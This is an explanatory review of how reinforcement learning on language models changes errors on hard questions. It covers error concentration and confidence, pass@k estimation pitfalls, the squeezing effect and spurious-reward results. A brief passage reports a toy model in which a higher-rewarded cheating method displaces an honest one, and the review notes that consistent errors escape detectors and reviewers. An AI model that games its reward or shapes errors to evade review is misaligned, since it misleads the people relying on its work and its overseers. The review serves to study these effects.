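# How reinforcement learning changes a model's errors on hard instances of a task

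## The question, and what counts as an amplified error

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Programs that play chess and Go far above human level learned this way, and AI developers now use the same methods to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that can be scored automatically. The training usually raises a model's average score, but its effect on the questions the model was already getting wrong is less clear. The average can rise even if the model gets worse at a few difficult questions, because a large gain on ordinary questions outweighs the loss.

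One type of error can become much more common while the overall success rate is still rising. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an agent that acts by writing and running code. Until round 20 of training, fewer than 5% of test episodes hit a runtime error. By round 24 more than 60% did, yet the overall success rate kept rising until round 26. As the problem grew, it was visible only in a log that split failures by type. The success rate later fell from 40% to 34%.

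The question is whether reinforcement learning makes a model's existing errors on hard instances more frequent, more uniform or more confident, or whether it merely fails to remove them.

Uniformity and confidence are on that list because they determine how easily anyone can catch an error. A reviewer who cannot check an answer directly might ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This check misses a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of automatic error detector on such errors. It labelled an error self-consistent if the model's top answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all had the same meaning. One detector, which looks for variety of meaning across samples, scored 0.88 on scattered errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on science questions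 but only 0.46 on self-consistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector trained on the model's internal activations fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding a second model helped, since different models seldom repeat each other's mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% drew the same consistent error from Llama-3.1-70B.

Majority voting has the same problem. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with about 64 samples per question, and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. If the most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes it more likely to win. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, another case of the average moving in the opposite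 direction from most individual questions.

Neither of these studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. They show why repeated errors are worse, but do not establish what causes the repetition. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical worry that training for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them.

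### Policies, rewards and baselines

An instance is one input of a task, such as a board position or a maths problem. The policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers or actions on an instance. For a chess program, the actions are the legal moves. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

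The reward is a number that rates an attempt. An automatic check assigns a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual goal as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the base model.

Most of the training methods at issue are policy-gradient methods. The algorithm samples an answer from the current policy and compares its reward with a reference level, the baseline. If the answer beats the baseline, the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so as to make that answer more likely; if it falls short, less likely. In symbols, for an answer y to an instance x with reward r and baseline b, the parameters move in the direction

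(r − b) ∇ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to y, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The difference r − b goes by the name of advantage.

Training compares each reward with a baseline because a raw reward carries little information. A reward of 1 is informative on a question that the model nearly always fails, but it should change nothing on a question that the model always gets right. The older way to set the baseline is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the reward. Group-based training instead samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average. Its best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, summarizes the idea as letting a question's other answers be the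 baseline.

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (here 0.43), which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Some variants skip this division. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), skipping it removes a bias towards questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but may be a disadvantage when it matters to learn from the only successful sample in a group. This is the situation on a difficult question. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question does not directly change the model.

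Supervised training uses a fixed set of worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that a policy-gradient run instead generates its own data during training by sampling from the policy. The policy therefore seldom gets feedback on actions it seldom takes. In self-play, the extreme case, a program plays games against itself and trains on the results. Small games may also have an oracle, an exact solver that gives the correct move or value for any position. A researcher can then check every move the program makes instead of inferring its errors from lost games.

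### Hard instances and rare instances

A hard instance is one that the model rarely answers correctly before the training being studied. A rare instance is one whose kind seldom appears in training. People often confuse the two, and many instances are both, but neither property implies the other. A sum written in Roman numerals may be rare but easy for a language model, while an olympiad geometry problem may be hard even though the training set contains thousands like it.

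Models also fail on hard and rare instances for different reasons. A model attempts hard instances during training but seldom produces an answer that earns a reward, whereas it might do well on rare instances straight away but seldom sees them in training. Sampling more answers per problem can help with hard instances. *DRIVE* (2025), a study of competitive programming, found that hard problems were slow to learn even when the model trained on nothing else, and that sampling more answers per problem sped up learning. Extra attempts don't help with a kind of input that is missing from the training set.

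Rare errors matter especially for safety. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that good average behaviour is little reassurance when an attacker can deliberately steer a system into an unusual state. It adds that training on fresh data as it arrives bounds only the average error, so single failures can still happen, and in some settings even one must be avoided.

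"Hard" is relative to a model and a cutoff, and researchers choose different cutoffs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a class of problems that the model fails on all eight tries. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, divides hard problems more finely. Zhou's "boundary" problems are those that the base model has less than a 10% chance of solving in one try but more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 tries, which implies a success rate per try between roughly 0.2% and 10%. Problems below that range count as out of reach. The finer division is useful because a problem that the model solves one time in twenty and a problem that it never solves may respond to training quite differently, and a test based on eight tries will often put them in the same class.

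### Three ways an error can grow

Error amplification here means that training increases the rate, concentration or confidence of errors a model already made. The error rate is the probability that a sampled answer is wrong. Error concentration is the share of a model's wrong answers to an instance that are the same wrong answer. Confidence is the certainty attached to a wrong answer, as shown by the probabilities the model assigns or by its written statements about its reliability.

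They can differ even on a single question. Suppose the model has four possible answers, one right and three wrong, and training changes their probabilities as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 50% |
| Wrong answer A | 40% | 45% |
| Wrong answer B | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong answer C | 10% | 0% |
| Error rate | 70% | 50% |
| A's share of the errors | 57% | 90% |

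Whether the training helped depends on how people use the output. The error rate clearly improved, falling from 70% to 50%, but the concentration of errors got worse, since nine in ten are now the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer asks twice and becomes suspicious if the answers differ. The second sample would have exposed 70% of the wrong answers before training, but exposes only 59% after it. The chance of getting the same wrong answer twice has barely changed, from 21% to 20.5%, despite the large gain in accuracy. A majority vote over many samples, however, used to settle on the wrong answer A and would now settle, slowly, on the right one.

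Concentration can also rise simply because other errors disappear. If training had removed B and C entirely and left A at 40%, A's share of the errors would have risen from 57% to 100% without A becoming more common. A would then be an uncorrected error rather than an amplified one. In the table, A rose from 40% to 45%, so it was also slightly amplified in the plainest sense. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the share alone, so a study also needs to report the absolute frequency of the repeated answer.

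A model's error rate depends on whether refusals count as errors. If a model used to decline a question 30% of the time and now guesses wrongly instead, its success rate has not changed, but it gives more wrong answers. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often fall sharply after this kind of training, so how they are counted can determine whether errors appear to increase.

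Confidence is the most slippery of the three, since researchers measure it in several ways. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, compare the trained model with the base model on one written solution at a time. For a wrong solution y to a problem x they compute

c = log(π_trained(y|x) / π_base(y|x)).

A positive c means that training has made the wrong solution more probable, and a negative c means it has become less probable. For the final answers in the table, c is about +0.12 for A and −1.39 for B. In a run on the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the values of c among wrong solutions developed a long positive tail. Many of these solutions had become much more probable than under the base model.

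Another measure is the model's confidence only at the point where it writes its answer. Bahuguna measured this on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability of the letter the model wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4 natural-log units, or odds of about 700 million to one. If sampled again, the same model would often choose a different letter, presumably with similar confidence. Errors can therefore be both scattered and confident, and a rise in confidence doesn't prove that errors have become more concentrated. The confidence a model states in words ("I am 95% sure") is a separate measure.

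### Pass@k

Many of the studies of language models report a quantity called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to an instance is correct. If p is the success rate, the probability that one sampled answer is right, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines the score for a whole test set as the average of this value over all problems. With k = 1, the score is ordinary accuracy.

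Large values of k make rare successes on hard problems visible. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. The last problem adds almost nothing to single-sample accuracy, but its pass@100 is 39%. On all 164 problems in their set, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

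Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions because both are averaged over problems. Suppose a base model solves the two problems on a test 50% and 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%, because the base model would probably solve the second problem at least once in a hundred tries and the trained model never does.

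Estimating pass@k takes a little care. The obvious method is to observe how often the model succeeds and put that frequency into the formula, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. It comes out too low on average, most of all for hard problems: with a true success rate of 0.005, even 200 samples contain no success at all about 37% of the time, and the formula then returns zero for every k. Their own estimator starts from n samples of which c are correct, and asks what fraction of all the possible groups of k among those n would contain no correct answer:

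pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This has become the standard.

One objection to pass@k is that it approaches 1 as k grows whenever the success rate is above zero, however small. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that at large k the measure therefore mixes ability with luck, especially in mathematics, where the answer is often a short number. A program that guessed at random among a thousand possible answers would have a pass@1000 of 63%. The objection is fair, and a drop in pass@k at very large k may be partly a drop in lucky guesses. It is weaker at moderate k, or where the check is a set of tests that a random program would not pass.

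On a single instance, pass@k depends only on p. In the worked example, pass@8 would rise from 94% to 99.6% whether the remaining errors were all A or spread over fifty different answers. Pass@k therefore provides evidence about the error rate, but measuring the concentration or confidence of errors requires examining the wrong answers themselves.

### What a fair test needs

The comparison has to be between the same model before and after training, because two different models also differ in data, size and other ways that could change the errors. The sampling settings also have to match, including temperature, which controls how much a model varies its answers. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a change of temperature can look like an effect of training.

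Measuring these errors also takes many samples per instance. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, calculate that if a model fails a problem in all 128 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below 2.3%. A single answer per problem is much less reliable, even with the randomness nominally switched off. When they ran an untrained model twice this way on 200 maths problems, it appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 problems and gain the ability to solve 6. When they judged each problem by its success rate over 128 samples, the model lost one and gained none.

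Researchers most easily overlook the requirement to measure difficulty and change on separate samples. Suppose a model has a success rate of exactly 10% on each of 1,000 problems and tries each one eight times. It will fail all eight tries on about 430 problems. A researcher who calls a problem hard when all eight tries fail will put those 430 in the hard set, where the measured success rate is 0%. With eight fresh tries at each, the same model will solve around 245 of the 430 at least once, and the measured success rate will return to about 10%. The rate rises without any training because the problems were selected for unlucky results on the first eight tries.

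This selection effect is large in practice. Xu, Yan and colleagues ran an untrained copy of the language model Qwen3-8B twice over problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, taking 128 samples per problem each time. On the first pass, 25 problems received no correct answer. On the second, the model "solved" 7 of them. Across 110 such comparisons, the rate of false gains averaged 17.6%. Requiring two correct answers instead of one cut this to 5.8%. They controlled false gains by pooling eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, for 1,408 samples per problem, and testing statistically whether the trained model did better than this baseline on each problem. They also put an untrained copy through every step of the evaluation and used any change in its results to measure the noise. Few studies of hard instances have used such controls.

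Choosing problems because the model failed them makes training look better than it is, and choosing problems because the model solved them has the opposite effect. Suppose a researcher lists the hard problems that a base model solved at least once in 256 tries, then gives a trained model its own 256 tries. The trained model will miss some of those problems by chance, and training will seem to have destroyed an ability. Zhou guards against this by sorting problems into classes with one batch of base-model samples and computing the base model's pass@k from another. Reports that training rescued hard problems and reports that it wiped them out can both contain this error, so readers need to check whether the problems were chosen for the base model's failures or its successes.

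### Corrected last, left alone or made worse

One expectation is that reinforcement learning corrects hard errors last. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a theory in which training has two stages. In the first, the model mostly samples answers that are already likely. Those that earn reward quickly become more likely, while the best answer, if it started out improbable, stays improbable. Once the likely answers can't become any more likely, continued exploration eventually finds the best answer, and its probability rises too. On this view, a remaining hard error is a sign that training is unfinished, and more steps or more samples would correct it.

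A more pessimistic view is that training barely changes errors on hard problems. A group of answers that all fail provides no direct training signal, and most groups on hard problems are like that. Zhou calculates that a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92.3% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and 66.3% of the time when it is 5%. The error then stays at about its old rate while the model improves on other problems. This view assumes that learning on other problems has little effect on the hard one, which is a strong assumption for a neural network, where every question shares the same parameters.

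Others expect hard errors to get worse because of the spill-over. Nguyen and colleagues report that learning to solve some training problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. In their runs, average accuracy rose throughout, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Training on the hard problems does not reliably prevent this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training a model on one problem at a time. Some of the hard problems improved its performance elsewhere, but many sharply degraded it, in some cases to below the base model's level.

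More than one of these expectations can hold. A problem that the base model solves one time in ten may follow the first pattern while a problem it solves one time in a thousand follows the second or third, and the success rate on a single problem may fall early in a run and recover later. The patterns are also hard to tell apart with a small experiment. In a short run, an error that training would have corrected last looks the same as one it would never have corrected. Taking only a few samples per problem can also hide a large drop. Suppose training cuts the success rate on a set of hard problems from 2% to 0.5%. With eight samples per problem, the share of problems with no success rises from 85% to 96%, a difference that could easily be chance on a few dozen problems. With 256 samples, it rises from under 1% to 28%.

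## What one training update does to a wrong answer

In the simplest case, a model trains on a single question with a correct reward and no randomness from sampling. The most common wrong answer then loses probability throughout training, so reinforcement learning does not inherently amplify a model's main error. If that answer becomes more likely, the cause must be something the simple case leaves out, such as random sampling, the details of the algorithm, or the effect of training on other questions.

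### The exact update

Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. It holds a score for each one, called a logit and written z_i for answer i, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Dividing by the normalising constant, the sum in the denominator, makes the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one answer's logit lowers the probability of all the others. A small increase in z_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers each other probability π_k at the rate π_i π_k.

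The reward r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is the success rate, p = Σ_k π_k r_k. Exact gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on p. Adding up the effects of z_i on all the probabilities gives

dz_i/dt = π_i r_i − π_i Σ_k π_k r_k = π_i (r_i − p),

where t is training time. A right answer's logit rises at the rate π_i(1 − p), and a wrong answer's logit falls at the rate π_i p. Training therefore pushes the commonest wrong answer down fastest.

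The log-odds between two answers are just the difference between their logits. For two wrong answers i and j,

d/dt log(π_i / π_j) = −p(π_i − π_j).

If i is the more likely of the two wrong answers, the update moves the odds between them closer to even. This applies to the most common wrong answer paired with each of the others, so its share of the errors falls, and error concentration falls too.

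The probability of the commonest wrong answer falls as well. If there is one right answer, the probability of wrong answer i changes at the rate

dπ_i/dt = p π_i [S − π_i − p(1 − p)],

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong answers. S is always smaller than the largest of those probabilities, so the bracket is negative for the commonest wrong answer. In the worked example used earlier to define error amplification, that answer rose from 40% to 45%. Exact training on that question alone could not have produced the rise.

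A less common wrong answer can become more likely for a while. If a model gives wrong answer A 70% of the time, wrong answer B 25% and the right answer 5%, one exact update with a step size of 1 changes these to 69.3%, 25.3% and 5.4%. B gains some of the probability that A loses, although the total error rate falls.

The usual penalty for drifting from the base model is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_base) over the trained model's own answers. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and drift is

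π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Every wrong answer has a reward of 0 and so gets the same factor, exp(0) = 1. The odds among wrong answers are therefore the same as in the base model. The odds of a right answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A question that the base model answers correctly once in 10,000 tries would end at 69% accuracy, but one that it answers correctly once in a million would end at only 2%. The penalty can therefore leave most answers to a very hard question wrong, with the same mixture of errors as before.

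These results depend a little on the update rule. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its advantage and then renormalises. With exact advantages, this rule also leaves the odds among wrong answers unchanged. So none of these rules sharpens the distribution of errors; the ordinary gradient flattens it and the alternatives preserve it.

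### Slow escape from low success rates

At a success rate of zero nothing moves, and just above zero training is very slow. With one right answer,

dp/dt = p² [(1 − p)² + S],

so the success rate grows in proportion to its own square. The bracket lies between 1 and 2 when p is small. It is near 2 if one wrong answer dominates and near 1 if the errors are spread over many answers, which means that training escapes a concentrated error up to twice as fast as a scattered one. The starting success rate matters far more. Climbing from 0.1% to 1% takes about ten times as long as climbing from 1% to 10%.

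Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient for an input shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small on a question that the model nearly always fails. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/p to learn the correct label, while supervised training on the right answer takes only about log(1/p).

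Progress can be slow even when the model does not have to find the right answer by sampling. Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label that, for some inputs, was not among them. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly.

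They also tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two early language models, on text-generation tasks. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Starting with supervised training raised this to 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not help. These models often continued the input text instead of doing the task. Newer models seldom have this problem on ordinary questions, but the same mathematics applies to any question at the edge of a model's ability.

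Sampling adds to the problem because most groups of attempts at a very hard question contain no success. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the developers chose a task far beyond the base model and included no easier versions. Every attempt failed, so the gradient was zero from the first step.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) later trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, the agent must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer will open it. After the key has failed twice, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the models' original training data showed a player switching to the hammer at this point, then applied reinforcement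 learning with a correct reward.

None of 90 runs learned the switch when the data showed it in at most 1 of 232 such decisions. Training also removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given the hammer. This drop is error amplification, and it presumably came from the many other decisions in which the key was right, because all of the decisions share the network's parameters. The exact gradient on the last chance to switch would instead raise the hammer's probability, though very slowly, because the hammer wins there about 57% of the time and the key about 34%.

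Whether a run learned the switch depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues computed the expected number from the base model before training. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. Spreading the same number of attempts over more groups worked better than making many attempts at a few problems, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256.

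At the 1-in-232 level, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues increased the training budget four or eight times, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, almost exactly the predicted number. Longer training would therefore usually correct an error that training had at first been making worse. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and small models, but on any task, rarer successes take more attempts to collect. Collecting 35 groups of eight with at least one success takes about 450 groups at a success rate of 1% and about 4,400 at 0.1%.

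Another remedy is to reward partial progress first, then only final answers. *ExpRL* (2026) uses reference solutions to score a model's sampled reasoning, then continues with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On the 2026 AIME, its best version reached 63%, compared with 58.75% for the best GRPO run without this first stage.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

For a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact update to

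dz_i/dt = π_i (r_i − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The extra factor is 2 when p is 50%, 3.3 when p is 10% and about 10 when p is 1%. Relative to a 50% question, a question with a 1% success rate therefore gets five times as much weight as it would without the division. Near zero, p grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5 instead of p². If the starting success rate is ten times lower, escaping from near zero takes about three times as long, compared with about ten times as long without the division.

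On a single question, the division multiplies the update for every answer by the same positive number. This changes only the speed of learning, so the probability of the most common wrong answer still falls fastest.

The boost is also much smaller in practice than the formula suggests. In a group of eight with one success, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 3.0, compared with 2 for an even split. No group of eight can have a larger factor than 3.0, however hard the question is. The formula is also symmetrical, so a question the model answers correctly 99% of the time gets the same extra weight as one it answers correctly 1% of the time.

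*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that skip the division. In the puzzle experiments, runs that kept the division needed about one and a half times as many successful groups as runs that skipped it, although the division might be expected to help when successes are rare. This may be because it also magnifies the effect of groups in which the familiar action almost always wins.

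### When a penalty helps another wrong answer

A real training run works from a few sampled answers instead of the exact gradient, and an individual update can point the wrong way.

The model in this example again gives wrong answer A a probability of 70%, wrong answer B 25% and the right answer 5%. If it samples B and the algorithm applies a penalty of one unit, the penalty lowers B's logit by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It raises every other logit by that answer's current probability, so A's logit rises by 0.70 and the right answer's by only 0.05. After the softmax, A has a probability of 89.2%, B 7.5% and the right answer 3.3%. Penalising one wrong answer has made the other more likely, and the right answer has lost a third of its probability.

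| | Before | Penalty on a sampled B | Penalty on a sampled A | Exact update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 70% | 89% | 58% | 69% |
| Wrong answer B | 25% | 7% | 36% | 25% |
| Right answer | 5% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

The harm averages out because the model samples A far more often than B, and a penalty on A moves probability away from A. Averaging the logit changes, weighted by how often each occurs, gives −0.035 for A, −0.0125 for B and +0.0475 for the right answer, which are the values of π_i(r_i − p).

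The averaging is reliable only if the steps are small or there are many samples. After a large penalty on B, the model draws its next samples from a policy in which the right answer is rarer. The exact update then raises the success rate only about half as fast as before. A few unlucky samples early in training can therefore delay the correction of a hard error, even if the expected direction of every update is right.

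Penalising a wrong answer that is already very unlikely can also make the right answer less likely. If a wrong answer C has a probability of 0.1%, taken from B's share, penalising C by one unit raises A from 70% to 79% and lowers the right answer from 5% to 2.9%, even though C has almost no probability to give up. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect, in which penalising an unlikely answer moves probability from nearly all the other answers to the likeliest one. The paper uses it to explain a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the pairs don't come from the current model, long training can make even the preferred answers less likely.

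*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a bare softmax with no neural network, so language models are not its source. The effect depends on whether training also penalizes common answers. A model that trains on its own samples rarely produces C, and it produces A often enough for the penalties on A to compensate. A fixed set of rejected answers does not provide this balance.

In group-based training, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the side effects of the rewards and penalties on other logits cancel out. The logit of an answer that does not appear in the group does not change. The example with a single penalty on B therefore exaggerates the danger for a model that picks whole answers from a list.

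But language models write answers one token at a time. If all the sampled answers that share an opening are wrong, every update to the next token is a penalty, with no reward to offset it. *SPS* (2026) describes this kind of squeezing in GRPO, where penalizing an improbable token barely changes that token's probability but concentrates probability on the most likely token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the analysis of DPO, also lists GRPO among the methods that use such negative updates.

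There is evidence that penalties on wrong answers hold back right ones in group-based training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports cases, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement, in which the probability of a correct answer barely rose, or even fell, after training that was supposed to raise it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and identifies two kinds of wrong answer that do the most harm. The first kind is an answer to which the model assigns low probability, as in the squeezing effect. The second closely resembles a right answer and shares much of its internal representation, so penalizing the wrong answer also penalizes the right one.

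To demonstrate amplification, however, a study would have to follow the most common wrong answer over a whole run, because a right answer can fail to gain probability without that wrong answer gaining any. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions against extrapolating from a single update, since rewards for right answers and later changes in the model can reverse the update's effect. Squeezing is a plausible cause of the overconfident wrong solutions that Xu, Sang and colleagues measured, but the algebra of one update can't establish that it caused them.

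### Equally rewarded answers

An update makes the most common wrong answer less likely relative to other wrong answers, because a wrong answer's reward is below the average. The same formula makes the most common right answer more likely relative to other right answers, since its reward is above the average.

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, studied the second case in a 2026 toy model with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. In the exact version, the high-reward action that starts out more likely stays more likely than the other, and the gap between them grows.

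The proof is short. Call the two best actions 1 and 2, let R be their reward, and let V be the current average reward. Then

d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = (R − V)(π_1 − π_2).

The average V is below R as long as the third action has any probability. If action 1 starts ahead, both factors are positive, so its lead grows. The lead never vanishes, because it would have to shrink first, and it cannot shrink while it is positive. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) and gives this simpler one.

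The advantage may grow slowly. If nearly all answers are already right and are split 60 to 40 between the two best actions, halving the error rate raises the odds of the more common action over the other by only about 10%. Random sampling can have a larger effect. When Geodesic started the two actions with equal probability and trained on small samples, different runs ended with very different mixtures, depending on which action was sampled first. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

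Two methods can earn the same reward in training even if only one of them would work on a harder question. The reward doesn't favour the better method, so the model tends to end up using whichever was more common. Checking only whether the final answer is right creates many such ties, because every solution with the correct final answer gets the same score.

Geodesic also tried unequal rewards. An honest method received 0.8, because it could solve only 80% of the tasks, and a cheating method received 1. If cheating started out rare enough, the model learned the honest method first and appeared stable, but switched to cheating with longer training. With exact gradients, the model always ends up using the method with the highest reward. With small samples, some runs found the cheating method early, even from starting points that had looked safe. Geodesic presents this three-action model as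 an aid to intuition, not as evidence about language models, which have far more actions and train on many tasks at once.

### Random rewards

Random rewards test whether an algorithm makes some answers more likely regardless of their reward. If a coin toss decides every reward, every answer earns ½ on average, so r_i − p averages zero for every answer and training should have no consistent effect.

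Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before this training, the model already often reasoned by writing code that it did not run. Training with spurious rewards (a category that includes random ones) raised the share of answers that used such code from 65% to more than 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve models from other families, including Llama3 and OLMo2.

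Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of samples, and clipping limits how much those updates can change each token's probability. Once a rewarded token has become, for example, 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective. A token that started at 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one that started at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Some common tokens never reach the limit, since a 20% increase from 90% would exceed 100%. On this account, clipping holds back unusual behaviour more than habitual behaviour, so habits grow even though the rewards are meaningless.

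Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that the result applied to particular algorithms, not to reinforcement learning in general. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLoo and REBEL, two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely. Its performance stayed flat with random rewards and improved with correct ones. GRPO and the older method PPO, which also uses clipping, could greatly raise or lower performance. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO favoured whichever option had been more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

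The role of clipping is still in dispute. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, which is hard to reconcile with clipping as the source of the gains. The model's output became less varied with clipping and more varied without it.

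Less variety in a model's answers is harmless if its most common answer is right, but on hard questions that answer is usually wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards on old AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little. Two stronger models did improve on those problems. The researchers suggest that losing variety can reinforce wrong answers when a model is weak for its task. That would be error amplification, but they measured accuracy and variety, not how often particular wrong answers recurred.

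They also propose an explanation for why stronger models gain more, based on how much learning signal is lost to random rewards. For a group of G answers with n correct, their formula for the expected loss of signal is n(G − n)/G, which equals the total advantage that correct grading would have given the right answers. Random rewards therefore destroy the whole signal on average, at any accuracy, so the explanation has to depend on fluctuations around that average.

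One suggestion was that spurious rewards worked on Qwen models because the models had already seen the test questions, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these rewards also worked without such exposure if the model was already good at the type of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. The study took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points on synthetic arithmetic problems and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Chance also had a large effect, and the best of 16 runs raised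 the later version's score from 13.5% to 80%.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test questions. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the training contained no maths problems, the improvement must have come from general habits that carried over to the test, such as how the model sets out its reasoning, rather than from correcting the answers to particular problems.

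## How training on common instances changes answers to hard ones

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training that makes one answer more likely also changes its answers to other questions, including those it fails on every attempt. The gains that Mao and colleagues got from random tokens are an extreme case of this effect, and the puzzle models' drift away from the hammer was probably a harmful case.

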